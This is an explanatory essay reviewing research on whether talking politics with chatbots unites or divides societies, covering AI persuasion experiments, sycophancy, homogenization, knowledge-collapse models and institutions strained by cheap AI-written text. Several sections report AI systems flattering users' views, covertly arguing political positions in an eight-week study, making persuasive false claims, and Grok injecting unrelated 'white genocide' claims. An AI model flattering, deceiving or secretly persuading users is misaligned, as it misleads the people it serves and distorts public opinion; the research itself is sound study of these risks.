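People who discuss politics with a chatbot often change their minds, at least for a while. Whether this unites a society depends on what the chatbots tell people and how often people talk to them. Some writers expect AI to help a divided public agree on the facts again, while others expect each political camp to have its own AI adviser that flatters its views. Experiments have measured how persuasive AI is, but they can't yet show which of these effects is larger across a whole country.

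### The hope for convergence

The journalist Dylan Matthews calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology, meaning that they bring people's beliefs about reality closer together, whereas social media drove them apart. Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* reports that the philosopher Dan Williams has built on this idea. Hvylya's *Anti-social media* reports that Williams thinks social media helped populists less by spreading fake news than by exposing voters to views that established media used to keep out. He thinks language models push opinion back toward what experts believe.

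Two neighbours might disagree about whether crime is rising. On social media, one sees a string of robberies, and the other sees posts mocking people who worry about crime. If both ask a chatbot, they will probably get much the same figures, because most people use one of a few models and the companies train these to give answers that experts would accept.

Kotran adds a commercial reason. Social media companies earn money by holding people's attention, and conflict holds attention well. AI companies build their models mainly for businesses, and a lawyer or banker has little use for a model that gets facts wrong. Kotran took the idea from a simulation that John Burn-Murdoch published in the Financial Times in March 2026. A simulation can't show how many people would believe a chatbot's answers, but in a survey Kotran cites, 42 percent of US adults used chatbots to search for information,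 and a quarter used them daily.

Chatbots may be less reliable on politics than on law or banking, though. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that many news organisations now block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while some campaign websites give them full access. It also reports that models designed to avoid accusations of bias often repeat politicians' claims instead of evaluating them. People who get the same answer from such a model would agree with each other, but their views wouldn't necessarily be closer to expert opinion.

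The comparison with social media also creates a difficulty for Williams. In an earlier essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he argued that social media mostly revealed beliefs people already held. If so, getting people to scroll less won't change their beliefs, and chatbots would have to change them by persuasion. The 2020 deactivation experiments also suggest that scrolling less changes opinions little, since people who left Facebook for five extra weeks kept nearly the same ones.

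### The fear of division

Chatbots took users' side in half of the quarrels where forum readers had blamed the user. They could do the same in politics, telling people on both the left and the right that they are correct. Some evidence suggests this might not harden people's views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI was told either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. Perhaps they had already heard most of the arguments for their own side. Months of daily agreement might still have an effect that a few conversations don't.

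People could also choose a chatbot for its politics, as some choose a newspaper. A company could serve one political camp by changing an existing model's instructions, without training a new model from scratch. This is still mostly a prediction. Demand for accuracy from business customers is a reason to doubt it, though a company could sell an accurate model to law firms and a partisan one to everyone else.

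AI also selects what people see on social media. *AI and Social Media*, a theoretical paper, describes how feeds that maximise attention keep voters away from opposing views, and how parties then become more extreme to match their voters. If people use chatbots as well as these feeds, the chatbots could bring opinions together while the feeds drive them apart.

Politicians and companies can also pay for AI persuasion. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models what happens when persuasion becomes cheap enough for a ruling group to shape public opinion as it likes. A single ruling group has a reason to keep the public divided. One reason is that when opinion is split almost evenly, the group has to persuade only a few people to get a majority for whatever it wants next. When two rival groups take turns in power, each may prefer more united opinion, because united opinion is harder for the other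 group to overturn. Whether AI persuasion divides or unites a country could therefore depend on whether rival groups alternate in power.

### When political advice divides people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) argue that there is a greater danger than the one many people worry about most, a chatbot that confirms what a user already thinks. In their model, an AI has more information than its user about some fact and gives advice meant both to be accurate and to satisfy her. The result depends on whether the user's beliefs match what she would like to be true.

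Suppose a city is considering rent control. Maria, a tenant, wants it to work but suspects it would lead to fewer homes. Peter, a landlord, wants it to fail but suspects it would do little harm. Their doubts keep their opinions fairly close together. A chatbot that tells them both what they want to hear would play down the evidence about fewer homes to Maria and play it up to Peter. If they take its answers at face value, she becomes a confident supporter of rent control and he becomes a confident opponent. The chatbot would need to distort the facts less to please a tenant who already believed that rent control works.

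In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), Egorov says that people torn in this way are probably the most likely to ask AI for advice. If he is right, the chatbot would do the most harm to people who might otherwise have compromised.

Users who expect flattery can correct for it, but they still learn less. If a chatbot calls every policy Maria likes "promising", she can't tell which of them are good, even if she discounts the praise. Warning people about flattery would solve only part of the problem. Better-informed users also get more accurate advice in this model, so AI could widen the gap between people who follow politics and people who don't.

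Real chatbots may not behave as this theory predicts. Researchers could test it by telling a chatbot what a user believes and what she hopes is true, varying the two separately, and comparing its answers. Egorov and Sonin show that such a test can reveal how closely the advice follows the facts, even though nobody can vary the facts.

### How persuasive is AI?

AI is now better than most people, and probably nearly all, at changing a stranger's mind in a text conversation. In American experiments described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, chatting with an AI for about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven leading models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They found that the models were more persuasive than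 standard campaign advertisements and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. People in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy, discussed it with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included the top tenth of competitors in a persuasion tournament, fundraisers with experience of about 10,000 conversations, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Most of the persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

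| Persuader | Change in agreement, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters do because it writes so much more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the coached debaters were as persuasive as it was. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This weakens the case that AI will bring opinions together,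 because a persuasive AI will bring people closer to the facts only if whoever runs it wants that.

Participants also gave more money after talking to AI than after talking to a fundraiser. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more.

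When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could give an advantage to campaigns that can afford the best models, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue. It could also help small charities that can't afford professional fundraisers.

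### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These experiments paid people to talk about politics with an AI that was openly arguing with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the effect of hiding the persuasion in everyday AI use. Companies could try such hidden persuasion. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

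The researchers built their own AI assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

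The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, but the shift of 0.034 standard deviations, which comes from a fuller measure of opinion, probably isn't.

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The argument was also weak, a passing remark of about 50 words in a conversation about something else. Even among people who saw it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

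The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as effects did in the British experiments, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after some months, close to the hidden campaign's effect.

A company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions is therefore unlikely to swing a country's opinions. Suppose a quarter of voters use the same chatbot and it moves 1 in 100 of them from one side to the other. That would move 0.25 percent of all voters and change the gap between the two sides by half a percentage point, enough to decide only a very close election. Velez and colleagues expect less movement on subjects people already feel strongly about. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and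 were less willing to keep using it.

AI that openly tries to persuade people is a bigger threat to opinion, but it works only on people who are willing to talk to it. Campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and they might find some willing people that way. Rival campaigns can buy much the same models, so their efforts may partly cancel out. If a chatbot's owner used it to sway its users, nobody would be arguing the other side.

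These results also weaken the case for convergence. Chatbots can't do much to moderate political opinions if people rarely discuss politics with them. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. However, someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe or why her rent went up may also form a belief that affects her vote. Because she wants the answer, it may influence her more than a remark she didn't ask for. Experiments on such everyday questions would test the convergence argument better than experiments on political debate.

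### Simulated societies that split

*Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Nature Communications, 2026) describes a simulation in which thousands of AI agents talked to each other, updated their opinions and chose whom to stay connected with. The agents formed like-minded clusters, and their opinions moved apart. The researchers ran the simulation with five language models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, and also tested remedies such as more varied contacts.

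Other simulations have ended in agreement. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes one in which agents converged because they were more willing to accept one another's arguments than to reject them. These agents had no distinct personalities and no network of friends in which separate camps could form.

Much simpler models show why the results can differ so much. Suppose each agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and when two agents meet, their opinions move closer only if they differ by less than some tolerance. Everyone ends up agreeing if the tolerance is high, but the population splits into camps that ignore each other if it is low, so the modeller's choice of tolerance largely determines the outcome. In a simulation with language models, the training and instructions set something like a tolerance, which may be very different from that of real people.

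As in other social simulations, the agents may only be repeating their training text, which includes a lot about political hostility. They also have no jobs, relatives or neighbours to give them a reason to get along with an opponent. Agents that resemble people in one way may also differ in another. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, found that AI agents, like people, connect with others similar to themselves, but that their toxic posts follow different patterns from people's.

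The Nature Communications paper calls its simulated society a "synthetic testbed" for trying out remedies, which is a reasonable use for it. Its findings about AI agents themselves will matter more if people let their agents post and argue on their behalf.

### When everyone gets the same answer

If AI does bring opinions together, people may lose some useful variety. In homogenization, what people write, think or know becomes more alike because they draw on the same few AI models. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reviews many studies in which language models produced a narrow range of words, styles, ideas and opinions.

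People may willingly accept AI help that makes them sound more alike. *Human AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models the choice as a trade-off between getting exactly what you want and the effort of explaining it. A best man could spend an hour telling a chatbot what makes the couple unusual, but he can get a good enough standard speech in a minute. Each guest hears a decent speech, and only someone who goes to many weddings will notice that the speeches have begun to sound alike.

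To compare chatbots with web search, Wright and colleagues had 27 AI systems write about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts per topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated an effective number of different claims for each system. A system that makes 100 different claims equally often scores 100, while one that nearly always makes the same claim scores close to 1.

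The top 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, about 19 percent higher than the 2,621 scored by the best AI system, GPT-5. But most model families had become more diverse over the previous three years, which contradicts the common view that AI output is getting steadily narrower. The same models also scored higher with web search than without it. On topics from particular countries, the answers often reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia.

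The gap matters less than it may seem, because hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about a topic. If most people read only the first two or three results, they may see fewer different claims than people who ask a chatbot in their own words. To find out, researchers would have to record what people read.

People who rely on one source also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 100 doctors misjudges a certain symptom 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. About ten are wrong on any given case, and the other ninety can correct them. If all 100 rely on the same model, which is wrong 5 percent of the time, they make half as many mistakes, but they are all wrong on the same cases, so none of them can correct the others.

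*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and two co-authors, models AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. In the model, local or specialised systems improved learning in every environment the paper covers. Replacing them with a single global system always made people worse informed about at least one thing.

### Could knowledge collapse?

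*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the most pessimistic version of this argument. In its model, AI gives people such good advice that they stop learning, and society gradually loses the knowledge that made the advice useful.

The model divides knowledge into general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how diseases work, and context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of investing, where people need to understand shares and bonds as well as their own income and tolerance for risk. The model assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as a list of symptoms doesn't help a doctor who knows nothing about diseases.

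People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps her patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. Under the model's assumptions, she is rewarded only for helping the patient. When AI can tell her what is wrong with the patient, she makes less effort and so contributes less to general knowledge. Her own decisions may still improve, so she has no reason to go back to making more effort.

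General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise it is, *E* the new knowledge that one generation's effort adds, and *s* how much the world changes between generations. The next generation then inherits

next *X* = 1 / (*s* + 1 / (*X* + *E*))

With invented figures of *X* = 5, *E* = 5 and *s* = 0.1, the next generation also inherits 5, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves new knowledge, *E*, to 2.5, the next generation inherits about 4.3, and inherited knowledge eventually settles at about 3.9.

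Learning about a particular case is less rewarding when general knowledge is poor, so people may make even less effort, reducing the stock of general knowledge further. Whether that stock settles or collapses depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call its elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, a 10 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 19 percent. If it is 5, effort falls by about 41 percent.

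The model's results depend on whether an elasticity is above or below 4. Below 4, better AI reduces society's general knowledge but doesn't trap it at zero. Above 4, general knowledge falls toward zero in a society that starts with too little, and in every society once AI is accurate enough. As AI improves, people's welfare first rises and then falls. MIT Stone Center concludes that governments might need to halt AI agents for a time and then cap their accuracy. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in this model, and they sound much easier to defend than capping accuracy, which could mean deliberately giving people bad medical advice.

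Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody knows whether the real elasticity is close to 4. When pay changes, people usually adjust their working hours by far less than an elasticity of 4 would imply, though it is easier to stop looking things up than to stop working. Curiosity and professional standards also keep people learning, since a medical student, for example, has to pass her exams however good the AI is.

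The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. This was already doubtful when the paper appeared, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI does add general knowledge, so the stock no longer falls to zero. They still find that people may learn too little unless AI can fully replace what human learning contributes. In that case, society as a whole might have more knowledge than ever while most people know less. Economists could count this as a success, but most people would depend heavily on AI.

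In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model disappears before the next arrives. In real families and workplaces, older people teach younger ones, which could preserve knowledge even when the young have little reason to seek it. But this protection would be weaker if young people asked AI instead of their elders.

The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. Public answers there had also helped later readers, whereas a chatbot's answer usually stays in a private conversation. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may still be working out the same problems in places researchers can't see. They may also be using the time they save to solve harder ones. Evidence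 from one programming website can't show that a whole society is losing knowledge, especially since AI is unusually good at programming.

### Cohesion or dependence?

People can agree on an issue such as inflation without becoming friends or trusting strangers more. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's political attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on how much they respected their opponents.

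Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a series of experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and felt less hostile toward the other side, when they thought the argument came from AI instead of a person. Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point when no opponent gets satisfaction from it. If this also happens outside experiments, AI could make disagreements easier to bear, even if it doesn't resolve them.

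Durkheim thought shared beliefs could hold a society together, but he had in mind believers who worshipped and punished offenders together. Two people who get the same answer from a chatbot at home share no such experience, and they may never find out that they agree.

Such agreement also depends on the source. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American writer Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann wanted experts to gather the facts and explain them to citizens and officials who couldn't investigate everything for themselves. No modern society could run without relying on experts in this way, but people can usually compare one doctor or newspaper with another. The choice was narrower on American television in the 1960s, when three networks gave most viewers much the same account of the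 world. For years, that account included officials' misleading claims about the war in Vietnam.

One way to tell cohesion from dependence is to ask what would happen if the source changed its answer. Suppose most people in a country believe a vaccine is safe. If they believe it because they understand the trials, or trust a doctor who does, many would object if a chatbot began to say otherwise. But if they believe it only because the chatbot told them, opinion could shift with the next version of the model. Users noticed when Grok began bringing up South African politics in answers about baseball because they already knew the two were unrelated. A change might go unnoticed on a subject where few people have independent knowledge. Surveys that record only what people believe can't measure this difference, so researchers should also ask people why they believe it and where else they would check.

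## Can institutions cope when convincing text costs almost nothing?

Courts, universities and newspapers do much of their work in writing, and people accept the results partly because they believe somebody competent has thought about them. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI will destroy all three. They think ordinary use, as AI's makers intend it, will wear institutions down until they fail, and this worries them more than misuse does.

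Many institutions use written text to sort people, papers and claims, and they sort less well once anybody can produce convincing text for almost nothing. This narrower claim has better support than the broader one above, which goes well beyond the evidence.

### How AI might destroy an institution

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, not a particular court or hospital. They first argue that AI weakens expertise. It looks accurate enough to replace human judgment, so managers who need to save money hand work over to it. Staff then get less practice, and know-how no longer passes from one employee to the next. When AI makes mistakes, somebody has to find and correct them, so Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI leaves the institution worse off whether it is right or wrong.

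AI also cuts short the process of deciding. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who gets a bill for $100,000 in back taxes and is told only that a reliable system calculated it. She can't contest the reasoning because nobody can explain it to her, and other taxpayers can't tell whether the same rule would apply to them. Automation also removes the chance for a person to object to an order. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm.

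Finally, AI isolates people. Colleagues who consult it instead of one another get less practice at disagreeing and feel less common purpose. An institution weakened in all these ways can't adapt, and it collapses as the public stops believing in it.

The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI led people to meet others slightly more often, but the trial didn't test whether any institution worked better. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which 42 percent of people who had received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague came to see the sender as less trustworthy, but sloppy work done by hand might have had the same effect. On expertise, they rely on a study in which office workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI, which doesn't measure lost skill. Their claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces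 an original idea is out of date now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

Hartzog and Silbey cite the harm done by an automated Dutch system that falsely accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. But a government could use the same software and let people appeal to an official with the power to overrule it. Today's language models can also give reasons for any decision, though these may not be the actual reasons for it, so courts may end up with many reasons that nobody has thought through.

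There is no evidence for the argument's last step, from weakening institutions to destroying them. The argument is also hard to test because it counts both AI's successes and its failures as damage. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses the tension between this sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies. One idea it discusses is AI built for a particular institution. If that would help, the danger lies in how institutions use AI, not in AI itself.

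### Compared to what?

According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies to Hartzog and Silbey by asking "relative to what?" He thinks they compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. Real courts are slow and expensive. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between flawed help from AI and no help at all.

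Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, notes that Perlman's law school has enthusiastically embraced AI and that the AI model Claude helped draft the reply. Neither fact makes the reply wrong, since readers can check its reasoning. Horwitz suggests the two sides differ over method. Perlman wants to weigh harms against benefits case by case, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as saying that the possible loss is too large and too permanent for that. Horwitz also points out that trust in institutions was falling long before AI, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire.

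Perlman is right about the single litigant. But helping everyone can have different effects from helping one person, because a country has only so many judges. If AI lets twice as many people file a claim, each may wait longer or get less attention. Whether this matters depends on what courts used to learn from the effort people put into filing.

### Why an expensive application is useful

An earlier section described a careful letter of condolence as a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 for the labour market. Suppose a job is worth 100 to whoever gets it, and an employer hires anyone who sends a convincing application. A strong candidate has to put in time and effort worth 60 to write one, while a weak candidate has to put in 140 because she must learn about work she doesn't understand.

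| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of applying without AI | 60 | 140 |
| Gain from applying without AI | 40 | −40 |
| Cost of applying with AI | 2 | 2 |
| Gain from applying with AI, if the employer still believes applications | 98 | 98 |

Without AI, only strong candidates apply, so the employer can infer that an applicant is strong even if she learns nothing from the application's contents. When AI leads everyone to apply, applications no longer distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

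A signal can still work when writing gets cheaper. If the cost fell to 30 for strong candidates and 110 for weak ones, weak candidates would still lose by applying, and strong ones would save 30 each. The signal fails only when a weak candidate's cost drops below what the job is worth to her.

The strong candidates don't necessarily lose either. Suppose there are 50 posts and 100 candidates, half of them strong. Without AI, the 50 strong candidates get the posts and gain 40 each. With AI, the employer has to choose at random, so each candidate has a 50 percent chance and gains 48 on average. The strong candidates do slightly better than before because they no longer spend 60 on proving themselves. The employer loses, because half of her hires are weak. But with only 25 posts and 25 strong candidates among the 100, a strong candidate's average gain drops from 40 to 23.

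### Hiring on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small jobs. They studied coding jobs, for which workers send a short written proposal and a price, usually between $30 and $250. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to see how long the worker had spent on it.

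Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on how well it was tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who wrote well-tailored proposals had put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

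These results come from real hiring, but they don't show who gained and who lost. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers choose, and fitted it to data from before language models. In the model, able workers find it easier to write a good proposal, and employers use proposals and prices to guess who is able. They then simulated the same market with no written signal, so that employers saw only prices and features such as a worker's reputation on the site.

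In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. This was partly because able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did badly once candidates competed mainly on price. Wages fell by 5 percent.

The 19 and 14 percent figures come from a simulated counterfactual, and nobody has observed such a change on the website. The simulation leaves out AI's other effects, such as making weaker programmers more productive, and assumes employers find no new way to recognise ability, such as a short test. The true effect on hiring could therefore be smaller, especially for permanent jobs, where interviews are worth the expense, whereas testing twenty applicants for a $100 job would hardly be.

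The total loss was only about 1 percent of the combined gains to workers and employers. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for hiring weaker workers. The change matters more for social structure than for total gains, because it weakens the link between how good workers are and how often employers hire them. The next section covers how this could affect social mobility.

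### The flood of research papers

Some of the best figures on easily generated text come from scientific publishing. Researchers post papers on arXiv, the largest preprint server, usually before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, about one for every four or five papers.

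On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while the site improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions kept rising, to about 42,000 in October, roughly 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen even faster without the cap, and one month is too short to judge its effect.

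Still, the cap was unlikely to cut the total by much, because few authors write that many papers. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found that the share of mathematicians with at least ten papers on the site between January and August more than doubled in a year, but only to 0.49 percent. Even someone with ten papers in eight months averages fewer than two a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to whoever submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

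Nee and colleagues found that mathematics listings grew by 33.5 percent in a year. For comparison, they combined other fields into a mix whose growth had closely matched that of mathematics up to the end of 2025. In 2026, mathematics listings exceeded this mix by 11.9 percent. AI's recent progress in mathematics is a natural explanation, but they didn't measure who used AI. Researchers in other fields use AI too, so the 11.9 percent wouldn't capture its whole effect.

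Some of the growth in papers must be good research that AI made quicker to do. But readers and moderators can't tell which papers those are without reading them.

### What happens to journals

Journals rely on outside experts, mostly unpaid, to review papers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20 percent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and that submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30 percent. On one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same years, so reviewers seem to have accepted at least as many reviews in total as before, but not enough to keep up with demand. Some ecology journals saw a similar fall in acceptance rates between 2003 and 2015, so the decline began before AI.

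Achim's model explains why hiring more reviewers might not be enough. Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious each paper is. Ambition used to be a sign of quality because weaker researchers struggled to produce large studies. When AI makes large studies easy to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, and the editor has to demand even more ambitious papers to tell them apart. Those papers take longer to check. Eventually the editor has to treat good and bad researchers more alike, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers, find reviewing less worthwhile, and do less of it.

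As research becomes easier to produce, the amount of knowledge that journals verify eventually stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This would never reduce verified knowledge if the editor could see quality directly, so in the model the problem comes from poor information as well as the number of papers. The model assumes that reviewers care about how much their work contributes to science, which seems realistic, though many probably also review out of habit or duty.

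*Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models authors who divide their effort between substance and presentation, and reviewers who reward both. In the model, a journal encourages substantial work only if the weight reviewers give to presentation stays below a limit, and that limit falls as good presentation becomes easier to produce. A way of reviewing that did no harm for decades can therefore start to discourage substantial work, even if reviewers haven't changed how they judge papers.

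They also show how a journal could lose its reputation suddenly. Publication is valuable because readers expect published papers to be good. If more junk gets through, publication is worth less, so some honest authors stop submitting. That raises the share of junk further, which drives away more honest authors.

An invented example shows how abrupt this can be. Suppose a journal has 100 honest authors and publishes everything it receives. Publication is worth 100 if all the journal's papers are genuine, 80 if 80 percent are, and so on. The honest authors' costs of submitting are spread evenly between 40 and 80, and each author submits if publication is worth at least their own cost.

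| Junk papers published | Honest authors who still submit | Genuine share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 80% |
| 30 | about 84 | 74% |
| 33 | about 70 | 68% |
| 34 | 0 | 0% |

The journal survives 33 junk papers but collapses at 34. Real journals would probably last longer, because they reject most of the junk they receive and their authors need publications to get jobs. But the example shows why an editor who sees a slow decline shouldn't assume it will stay slow.

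### Courts, consultations and complaints

No comparable figures exist for courts or complaints offices, which is a serious gap because these institutions affect far more people than journals do. The clearest case among public bodies is still the huge number of automated comments submitted on US internet rules in 2017.

To tell whether AI had helped or harmed, researchers would need to know how many court cases succeed and how long people wait, as well as how many cases are filed. Suppose a tribunal can hear 1,000 cases a year and receives that many, of which 600 are justified. AI then makes it easier to file, and the tribunal receives another 1,000 cases, 400 of them justified. If it picks 1,000 of the 2,000 cases at random, it will hear only about 500 justified ones, even though more people with justified cases have filed. If 600 of the new cases were justified, it would still hear about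 600.

The ease of generating text also affects what public bodies write. American courts expect government agencies to explain new regulations in detail. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe two reasons for this: writing a long explanation may force officials to think the regulation through, and it may show the court that the agency cares enough about the regulation to do the work. An agency that generates its explanation with AI could satisfy the court without thinking the regulation through or putting in the work that would show it cares.

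Similarly, an agency that wants only citizens' arguments about a proposal might use AI to predict them instead of inviting comments. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour object that this would deny people a part in the decision, even if the prediction were perfect. People may more readily accept a rule they dislike if they had a chance to argue against it themselves, and a prediction doesn't give them that chance.

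### Who gains from cheap writing

The old system was unfair to people who write badly. In an experiment cited by Bichler and Gopal, economists rated working papers higher, and were more willing to recommend them for a conference, when an editor had improved the language. Authors who wrote in a second language and couldn't pay an editor were at a disadvantage. AI now offers them much the same help for almost nothing.

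The same goes for a tenant who has a good case against her landlord but doesn't know how to set it out, or an able programmer whose English is poor. In Galdin and Silbert's model, the correlation between a worker's proposal and her ability was 0.55, so proposals were a useful guide, but employers who relied on them must often have misjudged particular people.

The programmer, though, loses much of the gain once everyone writes with AI and employers stop reading proposals closely. The gain should last longer in court, because a judge has to decide on the facts and can't ignore the documents.

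### Repairs and the people they shut out

Institutions are already trying to replace the signals they have lost. Most of their fixes either make submitting something take money or effort again, or rely on evidence that AI can't easily produce. Each fix burdens some people more than others.

Quotas are quick to introduce. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the arXiv cap has intensified a wider debate about how to protect the scientific literature. A quota spreads moderators' time more evenly, but it doesn't distinguish good papers from bad ones. Avasthi (2026) complains that rejected papers count toward the cap, and that the number of volunteer moderators now limits how much science people can post. The cap is hardest on productive people who work alone, since they have no co-authors to submit for them. But the number of single-author mathematics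 papers had grown by 54.7 percent in a year, so the cap may be restricting submissions where much of the growth is.

Some institutions refuse whole categories of work. For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, rejected papers about AI models and theories about AI's future, but accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy. The pause was simple to apply, but it also excluded careful theoretical work.

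Punishing offenders is fairer in principle because it leaves honest authors alone, but it requires finding the offenders. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts that arXiv's staff could check for fabricated or nonsensical content on the scale required.

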